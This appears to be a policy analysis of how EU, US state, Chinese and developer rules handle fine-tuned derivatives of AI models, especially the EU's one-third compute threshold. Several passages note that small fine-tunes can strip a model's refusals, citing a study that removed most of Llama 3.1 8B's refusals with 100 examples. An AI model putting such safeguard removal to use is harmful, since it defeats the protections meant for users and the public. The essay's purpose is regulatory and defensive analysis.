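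Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion weights, using 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or 10²⁵ operations. A bank then fine-tunes the model on 42 million tokens, roughly 30 million words of its own documents. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the fine-tuning takes about 10²⁰ operations, or one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The bank would need more than 4 trillion tokens to cross it. The result is the same whether the fine-tuning leaves the model's refusals intact or removes them all.

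Many developers do not publish their training compute. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of a general threshold. That threshold is 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

| Original model | Its training compute | Line if the modifier knows this | Line if the modifier cannot find out |
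|---|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Without systemic risk | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |

In the second row, the developer's silence lowers the line by a factor of 60. The bank's fine-tune would still be well below it.

The Commission expected few modifiers to exceed the guidelines' compute threshold at first, but Cursor probably has. According to a Cursor employee, the company's own training used about three times as much compute as had gone into Kimi K2.5, or nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it is probably the provider of that model.

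### What a new provider has to do

A modifier that becomes a provider does not always have to evaluate the model's safety. It has to document only its modification and the data it used, a limit that the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents as support for innovation. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. For a smaller model, the modifier may have to prepare some paperwork for the authorities but not test the model's refusals. If it releases the model under a genuinely open licence, it may not even have to provide the technical documentation.

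Under the guidelines, the modifier should assess systemic risk after a very large modification because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how it will change that risk. This implies that the original developer should be able to foresee the effects of smaller changes, including the bank's. That is a demanding expectation for models with systemic risk, but someone is at least responsible for assessing them. For models below 10²⁵ operations, which include most of those that firms download and fine-tune, the Act requires no one to assess systemic risk, before or after the modification.

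A customer can also fine-tune a private model through the developer's own service. The European Commission then decides who made the modification partly by looking at who controls the weights. If the developer made it, the result counts as the same model, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run starts, including quantisation and merging, as part of one life cycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final version explicitly applies the one-third threshold only to other firms.

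Under this broad view of a "model", the developer's duty to assess systemic risk covers its new versions and continues for as long as the model is on the market.

### How firm is the line?

The one-third threshold is meant as an indicator. The general test is whether the model has changed significantly, and the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. If somebody used 10²⁰ operations to strip the safeguards from a model with systemic risk, the Commission could argue that the systemic risk had changed significantly and that the modifier was therefore a provider.

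But the FAQ is less flexible, stating that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A firm that had read it and used less compute than that could reasonably expect not to be treated as a provider. Neither document binds the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

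The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists several delays and a new ban on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, but no change to the rule on modified models. Mayer Brown gives 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, apparently in error, since the Commission published them on 18 July 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act should take full effect in 2028.

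Enforcement has started, however. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

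### A different test for finished products

The bank may have duties even if its fine-tune is far below the compute threshold. Under the Act, a system that assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk, and its provider must test it, manage its risks and arrange for human oversight. A firm that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of the resulting system, however little compute it used.

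For these systems, the Act counts a change as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This test, based on a change's consequences, is much closer to aviation's rule on changed designs than the one-third compute line is. It could also catch faults that the compute line would miss, such as the credit model's answers citing sex or religion more often after fine-tuning.

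The Omnibus postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and until August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. According to Mayer Brown, the rules will apply to systems already in service on those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could launch a credit system in November 2027 and avoid the rules as long as it does not significantly change the design. That gives it a reason to put off improvements, including improvements to safety.

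### Relying on a similar model

A developer with several related models does not have to evaluate each one from scratch. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out when a developer may treat one model as "similarly safe or safer" than another. This rule is in the safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The code is voluntary, and following it helps a developer show compliance with the EU AI Act but does not prove it.

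The comparison begins with a "safe reference model". A full risk assessment must have found this model's risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received the report. The developer must also know the model well and have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference, one risk at a time. It may rely on the reference for, say, cyberattacks if:

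- it foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause that harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- it knows of no difference in the model's design, capabilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect an increase.

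*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the developer shows that Opus, the largest, is safe, and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little more to do for those two models.

A model that qualifies for a particular risk does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for all of them, the developer also does not have to publish a summary of its report on the model or send the AI Office the six-monthly update otherwise required for its most capable models. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

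These conditions are sensible, and they give a derivative a fixed model to match. Because they compare each risk separately, a version that has improved at biology could need new biological tests and still rely on the old cyber ones. But the conditions have two weak points.

One problem is the phrase "no known differences". Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while leaving its benchmark scores almost unchanged, and a developer that never tested the refusals would not know about the difference. The evidence on fine-tuning is now strong enough that a regulator could call it reasonable grounds for suspicion, but the code would be clearer if it required a test of the safeguards. Samwald and colleagues ask developers to leave a wide margin for uncertainty and measurement error, which should at least rule out a claim based on 100 prompts.

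The other is an exception for older models. A model that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the full assessment, if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The exception matters less as new models outperform the old ones, because a more capable model would usually fail the benchmark condition. It could still help a developer that wants to release a small model with an old one as its reference.

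In principle, a partner could use this route to rely on another company's evaluation. The code allows a reference model from another developer if the partner has all the information it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights. A firm that has only downloaded an open-weight model and read its model card would rarely meet that standard. It would need the kind of detailed agreement that companies seldom publish.

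### Changes that reopen the assessment

The code also covers changes to a model already on sale. A developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues list further training, new tools and more computing power for each answer as possible causes, because each can change a model's abilities. A change in how people use the model or in the products that contain it can do the same.

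If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change, but it can reuse the parts of the old assessment that still apply. Under this rule, before giving a chatbot its first tool for running code, the developer would have to consider whether the old cyber evaluation still held, even though the weights were the same and the change would not count at all under the one-third line.

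A developer may first hear of a problem from a customer. Developers that follow the code must tell modifiers and other downstream firms about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. They must then send their own first report to the AI Office within two days if their model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within ten days if it contributed to a death. These requirements fill some of the gap that licences leave, though the code does not oblige the bank to report anything to the developer.

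### Is compute a good threshold?

The strongest argument for a compute threshold is that a firm can usually work out which side it is on before it starts. It can do this from the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute used to train the original, without predicting how the modified model will behave, which researchers can't do reliably either. A firm that had to decide for itself whether its fine-tune made a "significant change" to systemic risk might hire lawyers, abandon the project or guess.

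The line also exempts nearly everyone who modifies a model. Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models, and most of the people who made them could not carry out a proper safety evaluation. If the line were 10²⁰ operations, the AI Office would probably receive far more notifications than it could read. A relative line also treats large and small models alike, as the European Commission points out, because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute.

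Compute measures how much training a firm has done, but a little training can do a lot of damage. Guo and colleagues removed most of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals with 100 ordinary examples. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight model on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold for a modifier is about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Even if each example had been 1,000 tokens long and the researchers had trained on the set ten times, they would have used only 5 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about one five-millionth of the threshold.

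Quantisation would never reach the threshold, because it need not involve any training. A series of moderate changes by different firms would not reach it either. If four firms in a row each used 30 per cent of the original model's training compute, the final model would have received more training from its modifiers than from its developer, but no single firm would have crossed the threshold.

A company might also cross a compute threshold without making the model any more dangerous, for example by using several trillion tokens to teach it Finnish and Estonian. This is a smaller problem, because such companies are few and can usually afford the paperwork.

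The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and says it may change its approach. The one-third compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide who should document a new model, but a poor way to decide whether the old safety results still hold. A firm should not treat the absence of a legal duty as evidence that they do.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that includes any fine-tuning the developer applies to an earlier model. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the law would not cover the 3 × 10²⁵ model in the example above.

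A developer of such a model must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also include a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks in the report. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. This lets the developer use its knowledge of its own models, but also lets it choose the test it has to pass. The public can at least read the test and complain if it is too lenient.

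SB 53 does little to regulate derivatives made by other firms. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that the person has used or intends to use, so on the most natural reading, a bank that uses 10²⁰ operations to modify another firm's model does not become a frontier developer.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law and is likewise aimed at the firms that train frontier models, not their customers. The version that legislators first passed, in June 2025, also covered models made by distillation if the computing cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate a frontier model's output, which can pass on many of the frontier model's abilities without copying its weights.

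SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt with derivatives much more directly. It defined a "covered model derivative" to include an unmodified copy, a copy with changes other than fine-tuning, a copy combined with other software, and a copy fine-tuned below a set limit. A firm that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have made a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. For an original trained with 10²⁶ operations, that limit is 30 per cent of the original training compute, close to the Commission's later threshold of one third.

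The main difference was below the limit, where SB 1047 would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that its model's derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to consider in its testing how people might modify the model. Critics feared that this would discourage developers from releasing weights, since they could not control what others did with them. Newsom objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, and warned that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later, although that law requires less.

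### Proposals in Congress

None of the three main federal proposals is law. Under the July definition of "deploy" in the FRONTIER Act, a developer that released its weights for others to modify would be deploying the model. The resulting duty would fall on the original developer at release. The definition does not by itself make every firm that later modifies the weights a developer.

How the other two would treat derivatives is less clear. Under the MONITOR Act, whether a fine-tuned version needs approval would depend on whether it counts as a new model. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which Hashim and colleagues describe as making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the bank's derivative harmed a customer, the bank and the original developer might each argue that the model was the other's.

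### China's shorter route

China comes closest to letting a product inherit an official approval. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. But if its product directly calls a model that another company has already filed, it can usually complete a simpler registration with the agency's local office instead. The product must display the name and filing number of the model it uses. By the end of 2024, the agency had recorded 302 filed services and 105 registered ones.

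The shorter route is for direct use of the filed model, so a company that has fine-tuned the weights cannot safely assume that it qualifies. This is a better test than a threshold of a third of the compute, at least for catching lost refusals, because the exemption depends on the model being the same.

China also tests for something closer to the relevant property. A 2024 technical standard calls for a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer, and for the company to reassess the model after an important update. But the tests mostly cover political and other unlawful content, so a filing number provides little evidence about whether a model would help with a cyberattack, and a foreign bank would learn even less from it about fair lending.

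### When developers retest their own models

California lets developers define what counts as a substantial change, so their safety frameworks matter more than they used to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all base their triggers for a new evaluation mainly on increases in capability.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, required a comprehensive assessment when a model had either four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute combines raw compute with better training methods. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this scheme with risk reports every three to six months, plus a further analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The new approach makes it harder for a series of small improvements to escape attention, because a report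 is due even if no single version crosses a threshold. It also relies more on Anthropic's judgement about what is significant.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the broadest triggers of the three. It covers new frontier models, and smaller updates and distilled models that prove unexpectedly capable. It also covers a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if the change means the earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's examples include releasing the weights and allowing customers to fine-tune the model.

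Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 requires a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

If a new evaluation is required only when capability increases, the rule will not cover a version that is no more capable but refuses less. OpenAI's wording could cover it, since a report on safeguards would no longer apply, but someone would first have to notice the change. Developers usually test refusals when they release a new model, whatever their frameworks require, so the gap is probably more serious for small updates than for major releases.

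None of the three frameworks commits the developer to evaluate each customer's fine-tune, but they cover the danger indirectly. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic told evaluators to assume that attackers might steal the weights or get around the safeguards, and so to test versions of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI did something similar when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. Such tests do not show whether the bank's model gives worse loan advice than the original.

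### Who should test derivatives?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, from the research organisation GovAI, argues that rules for a model's original developer alone may fail, because another firm can undo that developer's work by improving the model's capabilities or weakening its safeguards. It considers three responses: direct duties on the firms that modify models, duties on the original developer to limit the risks of modification, and softer measures such as voluntary guidance or clearer liability law.

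The case for direct duties is that the modifier chose to make the change, profits from it, and knows things nobody else does. The bank, for example, has seen its training data and knows what its customers will ask. But modifiers are numerous and varied, and the paper warns that regulating all of them could be impractical and stifle innovation. Also, a person who fine-tunes a model to make a weapon would ignore a duty to test the model.

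The original developer is easier for a regulator to find and has more expertise. If it keeps the weights private, it can inspect customers' training data, refuse some kinds of fine-tuning and test the results. It can't do any of this reliably after publishing the weights, so it can only try dangerous modifications itself beforehand and decide whether to release the model. A strict duty would therefore burden open-weight developers most, and would hurt the researchers and small firms that depend on them.

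Voluntary guidance costs little and can change quickly as researchers learn more. It may be enough for a careful firm that doesn't know that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, but a firm in a hurry can ignore it. Liability gives the hurried firm a stronger reason to test. The EU's guidelines do not change liability law, so a modifier below the one-third threshold might still have to pay for harm its model causes. But a court acts only after somebody has been hurt, and the victim may struggle to prove that the fine-tuning caused the harm.

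GovAI's paper concludes that rules requiring original developers to reduce these risks will be necessary. It makes a weaker claim about duties on modifiers, which it says may be justified where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. The European Commission puts more weight on keeping modifiers free of regulation, and presents its high threshold as a way to let the vast majority of them build on existing models. Philipp Hacker, a legal scholar, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, propose a middle course that combines a compute threshold with a check on whether the change creates or increases a risk.

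GovAI is right about the most extreme harms. A developer has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards from published weights, so it should find out what the model can do without them. The argument is weaker for ordinary commercial harms, such as bad medical advice or biased lending, because no original developer could anticipate every use, and the firm selling the product could test for its own.

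Such a duty could also be much lighter than the ones the EU places on providers. A firm that fine-tunes a model for public use could be required to run a short set of safety tests on both the original and the derivative, and to publish the results. It could detect a large loss of refusals at little cost with about 1,000 well-chosen prompts. Hobbyists who share experiments could be exempt. The firm would still need specialist help with rare or catastrophic dangers, which a short test would miss.
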